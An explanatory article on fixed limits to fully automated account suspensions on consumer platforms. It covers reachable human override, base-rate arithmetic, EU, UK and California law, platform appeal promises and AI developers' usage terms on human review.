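# Limits on fully automated decisions about users: reachable human override on consumer platforms

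## Automated decisions, human override and the fixed limit

Consumer platforms use software to suspend accounts, freeze money, remove sellers and deactivate drivers. Often the software detects the problem, picks the penalty and applies it before any employee sees the case. An *automation boundary* is a fixed rule that a named kind of decision about a user may not become final by automation alone. A person whom the user can reach must be able to reverse the decision. Users here include drivers, couriers and sellers, as well as people who shop, post or send money. The rule applies to *consequential decisions*, which have a legal effect on a person or a comparably serious one, such as loss of income, money or an essential account.

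Limits on fully automated decisions predate consumer platforms. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces them to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. A European directive of 1995 widened this into a general right, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has included since 2018.

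### One suspension, from signal to appeal

Marta, an invented seller, makes most of her living selling refurbished cameras on an online marketplace. The numbers in her case are illustrative. One Monday night, she signs in from a hotel on a new laptop and lists forty cameras she has just bought from a shop that was closing down.

The marketplace's software detects an unfamiliar device, an unfamiliar location and a burst of expensive listings. A person could already check at this point whether these signals are accurate and whether they have an innocent cause.

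Next, a model turns the signals into a score. In Rijo's general description, a company collects data, a model built through profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's traits or behaviour) produces a score, and a threshold converts the score into an outcome. Marta scores 0.97 on a scale where 1 means near certainty that a thief or fraudster controls the account. An analyst could open the file at this point and ask what drove the score. The threshold for suspension is 0.95, which someone at the marketplace set months earlier for all sellers, without knowing anything about Marta.

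Since the score of 0.97 exceeds the limit of 0.95, the software suspends Marta's account, hides her listings and holds €2,300 of her sales. An employee could have reviewed the decision before it took effect (*prior review*), but none did. Marta has broken no rule, so this is a *wrongful suspension*, the suspension of a user who did not break the rule in question.

The next step is to notify the user. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain to users why they restricted their content or accounts. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), an article in Internet Policy Review, describes how these "statements of reasons" also go into a public database that the European Commission runs. An employee could read the notice before it goes out and replace a stock phrase with the actual reason, which the user needs to contest the decision. In a complaint about TikTok, the German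 civil-rights group GFF alleges that suspended users often cannot tell why they lost their accounts and so have little to argue with. This is one side's account of one company, but Marta's case shows how it can happen. She can use a hotel bill and an invoice to answer a notice that lists "new device, new location, forty listings", but not one that says only "suspicious activity".

Marta appeals, and an employee reads the invoice and restores the account on Thursday. This is a *human override*, in which a person with authority stops or reverses an automated decision. It comes through *later review*, which is human review after the decision has taken effect, usually on appeal.

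None of this helps a seller who cannot get to the employee. An override is *reachable* when the affected user can use it in practice, free of charge and in time to matter, even if locked out. An appeal form fails this test if it requires the login that the suspension disabled, and so does a correct answer that arrives after the seller has missed her rent. The DSA includes part of this idea. According to *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of the text, Article 12 requires a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools.

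The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* gives a rough sense of how often software acts alone. Its filing format, set out in the Commission's *API and Schema*, has one field for whether software detected the problem and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. A marketplace could therefore report that software spotted Marta's listings and an employee decided what to do about them. In early September 2026 the database showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions, or about nine million such decisions a day. The platforms supply these labels themselves. The most common restrictions were disabling and removing content, so the 43% does not estimate the share of account suspensions that were fully automated.

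A platform can also measure how its human reviewers perform. The *reversal rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers overturn. If they review 1,000 suspensions and undo 300, the rate is 30%. It doesn't measure errors in suspensions that sellers never appealed. A low rate may come from an accurate model or from inattentive reviewers. To tell which, the platform can add a *seeded case*, one with a known right answer, to the review queue. Marta's file could be used this way with the names changed.

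Such a test checks for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a study published in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced ones.

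### What the law counts as solely automated

Five bodies of law bear on cases like Marta's:

- Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except where a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.
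- Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which replaced Article 22 there under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, permit most such decisions on condition that the company offers safeguards, including human intervention.
- The DSA, in the text that Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires online platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".
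- The EU Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through a platform.
- California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state approved in September 2025, impose duties on businesses from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

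The first two depend on the word "solely". A *solely automated decision* is one made with no meaningful human involvement. *Meaningful human involvement* is review by a person who considers the case and has the knowledge, discretion and authority to change the outcome. The UK Act contains the first definition. Article 22 of the GDPR does not define "solely", so Europe's data protection authorities explained it in joint guidelines, last revised in 2018. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish authority, the AEPD, quotes the guidelines' statement that a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

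The system that makes the decision may even belong to another company. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned a credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the firm that receives the score draws strongly on it. If a marketplace buys fraud scores from a vendor and suspends users who score badly, both companies could fall under Article 22.

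*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, is the most detailed reading of the UK rules. It was still a draft when the ICO's consultation (2026) closed on 29 May. It begins with what counts as a decision. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards is applying a rule that a human set, so turning down a card at the till is not a decision. A lettings platform that weighs someone's rental history, ratings and payment behaviour before it blocks a lease is making a decision, because it has evaluated a person. Marta's suspension clearly belongs with the lettings platform. A marketplace that closes every account that has no tax number by a set date is a harder case. On the ICO's reasoning this might not be an automated decision, though the seller loses as much as Marta did. An automation boundary that names "closing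 a seller's account" covers both cases.

The ICO's draft also requires human involvement to come before the company applies the decision to the person. In one of its examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and staff look at a case only if the customer objects; the ICO counts those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement. By the same reasoning, Marta's suspension was solely automated, even though it was reversed on Thursday. The reversal falls under the safeguards that the UK Act requires for such decisions: information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

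An automation boundary therefore differs from the legal definition. It concerns whether a decision can become final, so review before or after the decision can satisfy it. If Marta never appeals, the suspension stands, but the marketplace has still kept to the boundary as long as she could have reached someone with the power to undo it.

How much human attention an appeal must receive is disputed. A contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the DSA's phrase "under the supervision of" seems to let staff oversee the complaint system at a high level without examining every complaint. If so, a platform could comply with the DSA and still fall short of an automation boundary, which requires a person who can reverse the particular decision. The UK Act's provisions on the intelligence services set an even looser standard. They count a decision as entirely automated only if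 the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it, so an opportunity that nobody ever used would apparently be enough to avoid that classification.

### Designing, spot-checking and deciding

People are usually involved in automated suspensions, and platforms often point to them when criticized, but not all of their work amounts to human override. At Marta's marketplace, only the appeals officer, who opened Marta's file and restored her account, did work that qualifies. An engineer built the model and set the threshold at 0.95, and a quality analyst checks whether one in every hundred suspensions was sound.

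The engineer's choices affect how many honest sellers lose their accounts, but the engineer made them long before Marta listed her cameras. The ICO does not count design work as meaningful human involvement because it happens too early to change a specific outcome. Entering the data that the system evaluates does not count either.

The analyst comes closer, because she looks at real cases and may have the authority to correct the ones she sees. But if she samples one case in a hundred, Marta's has a 1% chance of being reviewed, and Marta can do nothing to raise it. The ICO's draft treats ad hoc spot-checks as insufficient because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Sampling is a good way to discover that the model makes mistakes about people who buy up closing-down stock, but it cannot replace an appeal.

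Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish *justification*, *contestability* and *recourse*. Justification concerns a model's use across a whole population. They define contestability as giving the affected person enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked. Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision in future. If the marketplace tells Marta that its model is right 98% of the time, it is offering a justification, which may be true even if her case is among the other 2%. A tip to register new laptops in advance is recourse, which could help her next month. To get this suspension lifted, she needs grounds to contest it and somebody who can act on them. Huang and Grote also note that the person contesting a decision has to find the error, whereas developers and the institutions that use a model have to show that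 it is reliable.

An appeals officer's involvement does not by itself make a decision human. An officer who confirms every score above 0.95 is only approving the machine's decisions. The EDPS reports that some researchers call this "quasi-automation", and recommends that organisations presume a system is deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

### A fixed boundary and a confidence threshold

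Many systems that keep "a human in the loop" send a person only the cases the software scores as doubtful, and handle the clear ones automatically. Suppose the marketplace does nothing when a case scores below 0.80 and sends it to a person when it scores from 0.80 up to 0.95. At 0.95 and above, the software suspends the account and no one reviews the case.

Marta's case never reaches a human reviewer because the model scored it at 0.97. The model assigned such high confidence because it had learned little about sellers like her. A confidence threshold cannot catch this kind of error, since the score that determines whether a human reviews the case comes from the same model that made the mistake. The EDPS says a common false assumption about oversight is that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. It explains that these systems often cannot judge the limits of their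 own abilities, and that even one that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built an explicit handover mechanism.

Under a fixed boundary, the kind of decision determines which cases go to a person. If the rule names "suspending an account through which a seller earns income", every seller suspended this way can reach a person who has the power to reverse the decision, whether the system's score was 0.81 or 0.99.

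Retraining the model also affects the two arrangements differently. Suppose that in a typical month 1,000 sellers score 0.80 or more, and 300 of them fall in the middle band and get a human review. The engineers then retrain the model, the new version gives more extreme scores, and only 60 sellers fall in the middle band. Human review has dropped by four-fifths without anyone at the company deciding to reduce it. Under a fixed boundary, retraining may change how many accounts the software suspends, but each suspended seller keeps the same access to a person.

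A platform can use both scores and a fixed limit. Scores are a sensible way to order the queue, or to choose which suspensions a person reviews beforehand and which can wait for an appeal, provided that no score, however high, stops a user from reaching a person. The drawback is that a real thief who scores 0.99 can also demand a person's time.

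## Why platforms set a fixed limit

If a platform lets every suspended user reach a person, its employees spend time on thieves as well as on sellers like Marta. How much of that time is wasted depends on the share of suspended users who actually broke a rule, which can be less than half even when the model is very accurate.

### How an accurate model suspends more honest users than cheats

On an invented platform much larger than Marta's marketplace, people sell, drive, deliver and send money. All its figures are illustrative. Each month its software scores 100 million accounts for fraud, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, actually break the rule. The model correctly flags 95% of these. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99.9 million accounts (the *false-positive rate*). The software suspends every account the model flags.

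That makes 95,000 correct suspensions and 99,900 wrongful ones, so 51% of the 194,900 users who lose their accounts did nothing wrong. The platform could still truthfully advertise that its model classifies 99.9% of accounts correctly, because nearly all the accounts belong to honest users whom the model leaves alone.

The explanation lies in the *base rate*, the share of accounts that break the rule in the first place. The platform has 999 honest users for every rule-breaker, so a tiny error rate among the honest produces as many suspensions as a high success rate among the rule-breakers. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of rule-breakers that the model catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

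$$\text{wrong share} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+cb}$$

The table compares the original model with one that has a tenth of its false-positive rate.

| Illustrative monthly figures | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers suspended | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Honest users suspended | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| All suspensions | 194,900 | 104,990 |
| Share that are wrong | 51% | about 10% |

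With the better model, the platform still takes accounts from nearly 10,000 honest people a month. The base rate matters just as much. If the platform keeps the original model but drives away half the fraudsters, so that only 0.05% of accounts break the rule, the share of account removals that are wrong rises to 68%.

A real platform's figures may differ widely from these. Outsiders can rarely calculate them, because finding a false-positive rate requires knowing which suspended users were honest.

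### Arguments for a fixed rule

The arithmetic supports using a better model as much as adding a human reviewer. The case for a person starts with the fact that a model repeats its mistakes. If one fraud analyst in a hundred distrusts sellers who buy closing-down stock, that analyst will review about 1% of those sellers. A model with the same flaw would apply it to all of them, every time it reviewed them. If the illustrative platform's errors were random, an honest user would have about a 1.2% chance of being wrongly suspended in any year. With one model, some kinds of user would face almost no risk while others would lose their accounts repeatedly.

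If the same model reviewed an appeal using the same data, it would produce the same answer. A person can accept evidence that the model never had, such as Marta's invoice, and can warn the engineers when forty similar invoices arrive in a week. A second, separately built model might do part of this job, but it would be a poor check if engineers trained it on the platform's past suspensions, because the first model's mistakes would then count as correct answers.

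Errors can also spread to other platforms. According to Uber's US page *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts*, participating companies share information through the screening firm HireRight about drivers they have deactivated for the most serious safety incidents. If one company wrongly deactivates a driver for such an incident, the driver could lose work at others too.

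Some losses remain after a decision is corrected. An override gives Marta her account back, but not the buyers who went elsewhere while her listings were hidden. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* describes a video creator who appealed on 1 October 2025 and was still waiting on 8 November, when YouTube replied that manual review takes time. If the creator lived on the channel's income, they had lost more than five weeks of it. This argument supports fast review more than review as such. It is weak where a decision does the user no lasting harm, such as hiding a holiday photo for an hour, so it is relevant to which decisions a limit should name.

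People also seem more willing to accept decisions that they can question. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully, a belief that accuracy alone does not create. Drawing on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, Abiri argues that people accept even unfavourable decisions more willingly when an authority explains itself in terms they can follow. He proposes a principle of contestation: accessible ways to challenge a decision, impartial review and effective redress. He also recommends that companies publish stable principles stating what a system will not do. This supports a fixed rule in particular, because a seller can learn in advance that no suspension is final without a person, whereas she cannot know how a manager would weigh her case.

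Abiri's argument for impartial review supports *human* review only if users would not regard a second machine as impartial. That is plausible, but his argument does not establish it. It is also risky for a company to pursue acceptance as its only goal, because an appeal process could achieve it by soothing people without correcting anything. In his view, good appeals can make the way a platform applies its rules more legitimate, but they cannot explain why a private company should hold that power at all.

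Legal exposure gives companies a more self-interested reason to set a fixed limit. Rules in the EU, the UK and California impose duties on companies for many of these decisions. Breaching some of those duties can lead to fines, and users can sue. *Slawson et al v. DoorDash, Inc* (2026), a class action complaint in a Washington State court, alleges that the delivery company DoorDash deactivates workers without the notices, records and full appeal process that a local ordinance requires. ClassActionU, a website about class actions, describes a driver's claim that DoorDash sent him an automated denial within minutes of his appeal. With a single rule for every suspension, a company at least doesn't have to work out which of these laws applies to each account.

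However, the law protects users only where it applies. Under Uber's *Seattle Deactivation Challenge Procedure Policy*, couriers have 90 days to challenge a deactivation, a member of Uber's team reviews the account, and the company sends a written answer within 14 days. A company that cared only about legal exposure could offer this process in Seattle and nothing like it in a city where no law requires it.

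The remaining argument, cost pressure, most directly favours a *fixed* rule over good judgement in each case. Suppose that at each quarterly budget review, a manager at the illustrative platform ends human review for the tenth of the remaining cases where reviewers find the fewest errors. Each cut is easy to defend, but after two years only 43% of the original cases still go to a person, even though nobody ever decided to make so large a reduction. The savings appear in the budget at once, while most of the harm falls on people who have lost their accounts, and their losses aren't recorded in any budget. Under a fixed rule, even the first cut is a breach that someone has to authorise.

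This argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on a comparison of companies with and without such rules. Managers can still weaken a fixed rule by cutting the time per case from ten minutes to one, or avoid it by reclassifying a suspension as something the rule doesn't name. The rule makes erosion easier to see if someone also checks for these tactics.

### Objections

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they sometimes repeat the machine's, as the radiologists in the EDPS's example did. But a reviewer on the illustrative platform sees only suspended users, so she needs to be more accurate than the model only for that group, not across all 100 million accounts. The model is right about just 49% of suspended users.

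Suppose half the wrongly suspended users and one in ten of the rule-breakers appeal, making 59,450 appeals in total. If reviewers restore 80% of the honest users who appeal and 5% of the rule-breakers who do, they return 39,960 accounts to honest users and 475 to rule-breakers. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they restore 3,996 honest users and the same 475 rule-breakers. At 0.001%, they restore only about 400 honest users, fewer than the number of rule-breakers. The argument from accuracy therefore weakens as models improve. For a model that good, a defender of the rule would have to rely on the other arguments, or on the judgement that taking away an honest person's living is worse than readmitting a rule-breaker.

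A second worry is that waiting for human approval would expose victims to abuse for longer. If a person had to approve every suspension and each approval took two days, the illustrative platform's 95,000 detected rule-breakers would have 190,000 extra account-days in which to defraud or harass people. An automation boundary does not require this delay, because a person may review the case after the software has acted. Similarly, Uber may remove access without notice for safety reasons, according to its US page.

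Even so, some of the 475 readmitted cheats would hurt someone, and a victim may find it distressing that the person she reported can appeal at all. Companies sometimes exclude the most serious accusations from review for this reason. Uber's *Colorado deactivation policy* (2026) states that drivers should be able to request a review when they lose access for more than seven days, "outside of the most serious cases". Yet a false report of assault harms a driver more than a false report of a late delivery, so this exception removes a check where a mistake does the driver the most harm. A platform can keep such an account suspended during the review and still let a person reverse the decision.

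Cost is the objection most likely to persuade a finance department. If each review takes ten minutes and a reviewer handles cases for 130 hours a month, the illustrative platform needs 76 reviewers for its 59,450 appeals, or 250 if every suspended user appeals. At €4,000 a month each, 250 reviewers would cost €1 million a month, or one cent per account. A better model lowers this cost because it produces fewer suspensions to review.

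Real volumes can be far larger. EarlyGame's *YouTube plans to use more AI moderation, community fears false bans* quotes a post in which YouTube said it terminated over 12 million channels in 2025 and 20.5 million in the last quarter of 2023 alone. Spending ten minutes on each of those 20.5 million would occupy nearly 8,800 reviewers for the whole quarter. YouTube added that one scam account can have hundreds of channels, so the number of people who could have appealed was far smaller. But fraud rings could raise the number of appeals again by automating them. A platform can put those appeals at the back of the queue even under a fixed rule.

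The hardest objection to answer is that a reviewer in name only gives users false comfort. In November 2025, YouTube was telling creators that staff reviewed appeals manually, but PPC Land recounts that creators were reporting rejections within minutes of appealing. Search Engine Journal describes templated replies, and channels that YouTube restored only after their owners drew attention on X or Reddit. According to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* (2025), YouTube responded on 13 November that its staff had reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels concerned, upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned a handful and found no bugs.

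Neither side's account settles the matter. A rejection within minutes suggests automation, but a person who spends ninety seconds on a case could also reply that fast, and creators who won quickly had less reason to complain in public. YouTube was checking its own work. Its statement, quoted by Search Engine Journal, that it reverses only "a small percentage" of enforcement actions is weak evidence of accuracy. If just 5% of the illustrative platform's wrongly suspended users appealed and all of them won, the platform would reverse 2.6% of its suspensions even though 51% were wrong.

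The objection holds against a rule that requires only a human presence. Such a rule may be worse than none, because users, regulators and the company's own managers stop looking for errors once they believe someone is checking. An automation boundary also requires that the person be able to reverse the decision, and a platform can use seeded cases to test whether its reviewers do so when they should.

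### What platforms have promised

Uber has made the plainest public commitment on appeals. *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (April 2026) states, "Every appeal is evaluated by a real person—never by automated systems alone." This promise covers only appeals, so software may still make the first decision. The document does not specify what power the reviewer has or how soon Uber must answer. It uses "deactivation" only for a permanent loss of access, although drivers can also appeal when they lose certain kinds of work.

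Such definitions determine what the promise covers. On its US page, Uber classes a failed background check as a loss of eligibility rather than a deactivation, so drivers generally can't use the in-app appeal process to contest it unless local law provides otherwise. A driver whose record the screening firm has confused with that of someone with the same name loses the same income under either label.

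Uber's promise of human review also varies by country. In the United States, Uber says manual reviews "will always play a role". *Understanding why drivers can lose access to their accounts*, its page for Italy, is firmer: "there will always be a manual human review". *Understanding why drivers and couriers can lose access to their accounts*, its page for Ghana in an August 2025 copy, promises such a review only "where possible". Manual reviews could play a role in the American system without anyone looking at a given driver's case, and the Ghanaian wording lets Uber decide what is possible. Uber was more candid about this gap in *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation for Minnesota officials, where it said humans were involved in the "vast majority" of account access decisions, which means a minority were made without them.

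DoorDash describes its appeals process as "driven by human decision-making and oversight". "Oversight" could mean reading every appeal or supervising a system that answers them. DoorDash tells couriers in *How to appeal Dasher account deactivations?* that "a specialized team" will review appeals sent through its form, but that this process covers only certain deactivations.

YouTube uses automation alone where its systems have "a high degree of confidence" that content violates its rules, and sends other suspect material to trained reviewers. But it commits to a fixed rule of human review before it acts on videos that users have flagged. It removes spam automatically, and owners of terminated accounts can appeal. Human reviewers take part in those appeals, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*, but this is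 a looser commitment than Uber's promise about every appeal.

### What AI developers require of their customers

A platform that builds its enforcement software on another company's AI model also accepts that company's terms of use. Four developers' terms restrict automated decisions about people: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026, version effective from 20 November), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (latest version effective from 12 November 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude*, 2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Cohere's *Usage Policy* (November 2024).

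| Developer | Operative words | What the policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Who reviews, when, and with what power |
| Anthropic | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation, "with the authority to change or modify it" | How closely the person must look at each case |
| Google | No decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" in high-risk domains | What supervision involves, and whether it extends to every case |
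| Cohere | No "automated determinations about individuals" in domains affecting rights, safety or essential services | Whether human review makes a determination acceptable |

Anthropic's terms are the most exact. In one respect they are also stricter than an automation boundary, because the review must come before anyone acts on the recommendation. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and the affected person must learn that AI played a part. But the requirement applies only to listed areas, which include suspending a worker, and that might cover a driver. The list doesn't mention closing a seller's or shopper's account. Anthropic also exempts uses in which its model applies a fixed rule without judging the individual. If another company's software scored Marta at 0.97 and Anthropic's model, Claude, merely carried out the instruction to suspend anyone above 0.95, the exemption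 would apparently apply.

OpenAI's list of areas is open-ended and includes "other consequential interests", so it covers Marta's suspension more clearly. However, OpenAI does not define "human review", and *Using Operator in line with our policies* instead refers to "human involvement" in its rule for the ChatGPT agent, which could mean much less. Cohere's usage policy does not mention human review, but its *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* (2024) advises against using those models "on their own" for decisions with a significant impact on people and lists "Human-outside-the-loop" as a form of misuse.

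Where the law permits, Anthropic waives prior human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim. A platform could similarly let software restore Marta's account as soon as it finds her suspension mistaken, and require human review only before a refusal.

The developers have revised these terms repeatedly, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* referred to high-stakes "decisions", while the newer text refers to "actions" and explicitly includes transactions and other steps. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of August 2025 narrowed its requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses, but the 2026 version applies to anyone who uses its products for the listed recommendations. Google loosened its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* in December 2024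 by adding the words "without human supervision". An earlier 2024 copy has the same opening words as Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which bars automated decisions in areas such as finance and employment, even if they are supervised.

All four developers also allow exceptions. OpenAI may exempt particular partners case by case, and Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers, and Cohere may authorise limited exceptions for research. These exceptions bring back some of the case-by-case weighing that a fixed rule is meant to prevent.

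These duties do little directly for a suspended user. The platform owes them to its AI supplier, which can cut off a customer that breaks them, but none of the four policies gives Marta a way to reach the reviewer. A marketplace that built its own fraud model doesn't have to follow these policies. OpenAI also suspends users of its own services. It tells them in the same *Usage policies* that they can appeal and that it "will work to make things right", but it does not say there that a person will decide the appeal.

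## Deciding which decisions the limit covers

Before a platform can apply a fixed limit, it has to name the decisions the limit covers. Its existing labels are a poor starting point, as Uber's narrow use of "deactivation" shows. It is safer to list everything the software can do to a user, then sort the list into categories.

### Listing what the software can do to a user

Engineers can search the code for every command that changes what a user may do, see or receive, such as suspend, hide, hold, lock, charge, refuse or label. Support staff then check recent complaints for losses that don't match any command on the list. The ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* advises services to assess each stage of their moderation separately. When the software suspended Marta's account, it also held the money from her sales. If the list covered both actions under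 "suspension", the hold might continue on its own timer after an employee restored the account, and Marta would be able to sell again but have no money to buy stock.

For each action, the platform records what the user loses, for how long, and whether anyone can undo it. Reversing an action does not always restore what the user lost. If the software deletes a photographer's archive along with her account, an employee can reopen the account but cannot recover the pictures.

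The Canadian government asks its departments similar questions before they automate a decision. An older version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* placed effects on a scale from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". In the current version, the answers produce a percentage, which assigns the project to one of four impact levels, each with its own precautions. A platform can borrow the questions, but a percentage is a poor basis for a fixed limit because a mild answer to one question can offset a severe answer to another. A three-day payout freeze is brief and reversible, yet a courier could lose the van she rents by the week because of it.

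A simpler rule is based first on what the action takes away. If the user loses income, money or an essential account, the limit applies from the start, however long the action is meant to last. For lesser losses, such as the ability to comment, whether the limit applies depends on the action's length and reversibility. Two employees should classify the same list of actions separately. Where they disagree, the wording is probably too vague to serve as a fixed rule.

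The same action can ruin one user and barely inconvenience another, and software often cannot distinguish the two. In its draft guidance on automated decisions, the ICO tells companies to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can separate the two groups. The illustrative platform suspends 99,900 honest users each month. Suppose 5% of them live on what they earn there. If the platform accepted appeals only from users whom a filter identified as earners, and the filter caught 90% of them, about 500 people a month would lose their living and be unable to appeal.

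### Small penalties that add up to a ban

As an illustration, suppose a marketplace gives a seller one strike for each listing its software removes and closes the account at the third strike in 90 days, and the software wrongly removes 2% of honest sellers' listings. If the errors are independent, an honest seller who lists 40 cameras in that time has about a 4.6% chance of losing her account. If the software instead misjudges either all of a seller's cameras or none of them, only 2% of honest sellers lose their accounts, but the same people will keep losing them.

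A platform that classifies each action separately would miss this danger. Removing one listing is a minor penalty. Closing an account at the third strike applies a rule set in advance, so on the ICO's reasoning it might not count as a decision. A seller could lose her income through a series of steps that the platform never classified as serious.

To prevent this, the record for each small penalty should list any larger penalty it leads to. The limit then covers the closure, and the person who reviews the closure must also be able to cancel the strikes that led to it. Otherwise, she could only recount the strikes.

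### How serious a decision must be

Laws on automated decisions also differ in how they separate serious effects from trivial ones. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out the European test in its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them "similarly significantly". The Court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if no user objects.

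The GDPR does not define a "similarly significant" effect. Its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved. Courts have to judge other effects by comparison with these. In a case against Meta, a Belgian appeal court considered two penalties the company had imposed on a user, Vandendriessche. They were the removal of a handful of his posts and a *shadow ban*, which hides an account or its posts from other people, usually without telling the owner. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found that the shadow ban affected him significantly because it greatly reduced his reach, but that the removals did not. That leaves open how many removals would have been enough.

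UK law has the same test of legal or similarly significant effects. Under the ICO's draft, companies should consider the effect on someone's finances, work, health, education, housing, essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can qualify, but recommending films on a streaming service usually does not. A decision that hardly affects most people may still seriously affect a child. The list of areas helps a platform identify decisions that might be covered, but it does not set a minimum size of effect, and almost any account closure affects someone's choices.

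In its content moderation guidance, which still refers to the older Article 22, the ICO applies its distinction between decisions and pre-set rules to illegal material. If software removes links that exactly match a list of web addresses where people have found child sexual abuse material, the ICO does not count the removal as the system's decision. It is more likely to count removals by a classifier or by perceptual hash matching, which can recognise a slightly altered picture. The distinction makes sense for content, because a person has examined the page, but less sense for penalties on users, because the manager who wrote "close the account at the third strike" had not examined any particular seller.

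California uses a closed list. The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, define a "significant decision" as one that results in the provision or denial of any of the following:

- financial or lending services
- housing
- education enrolment or opportunities
- employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation
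- healthcare services

An ordinary social media ban falls outside this list. The CPPA had proposed to include "essential goods and services", which might not have covered a social network either. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency deleted this phrase, along with "insurance", "criminal justice" and "access to", to simplify implementation for businesses. The agency may revisit the definition.

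The answer may change if the ban costs someone paid work. The definition of contracting opportunities includes "suspension, and termination", so the list covers a self-employed driver whom the software deactivates. A video creator who receives a share of advertising revenue is a less clear case, because the definition does not specify whether that arrangement counts as independent contracting. Closing someone's account on a payment app probably qualifies, since financial services include "transmitting or exchanging funds".

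The list also treats two ways of reducing a driver's income differently. Software makes a significant decision when it suspends a self-employed driver, but apparently not when it sends her half as many trips, because the CPPA limited "allocation or assignment of work" to employees.

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, accused the agency of caving in to large companies. The agency did narrow the rules considerably, although it also removed an exception that would have let businesses refuse opt-outs for security, fraud prevention or safety reasons. The agency says its definition is consistent with the GDPR. That is hard to accept for social media bans, because California's list excludes most of them from the start, while a European court can find that a ban has a significant effect.

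Canada's rules for its own government are broader than any of these. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support a decision that could affect someone's "legal rights, privileges or interests".

The advantage of a closed list is that users and staff can check in advance what it covers. A platform can get the benefits of both approaches by using the open European test to find serious losses and then publishing its own closed list.

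### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, had supplied the lender with negative information about her. When she asked what SCHUFA knew, it told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It described its method in broad terms but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

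The data protection commissioner in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ went to court, and the judges asked the CJEU whether producing a score could count as an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The Court judged the effect on applicants serious enough because the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It concluded that the score itself is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA could therefore produce such scores only under one of Article 22's exceptions and with that exception's safeguards.

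The Court also wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of how the scoring worked. The bank might have owed her one, but it generally would not have had the information to provide it. A seller can face the same problem when a marketplace suspends her over a fraud score it bought from another company.

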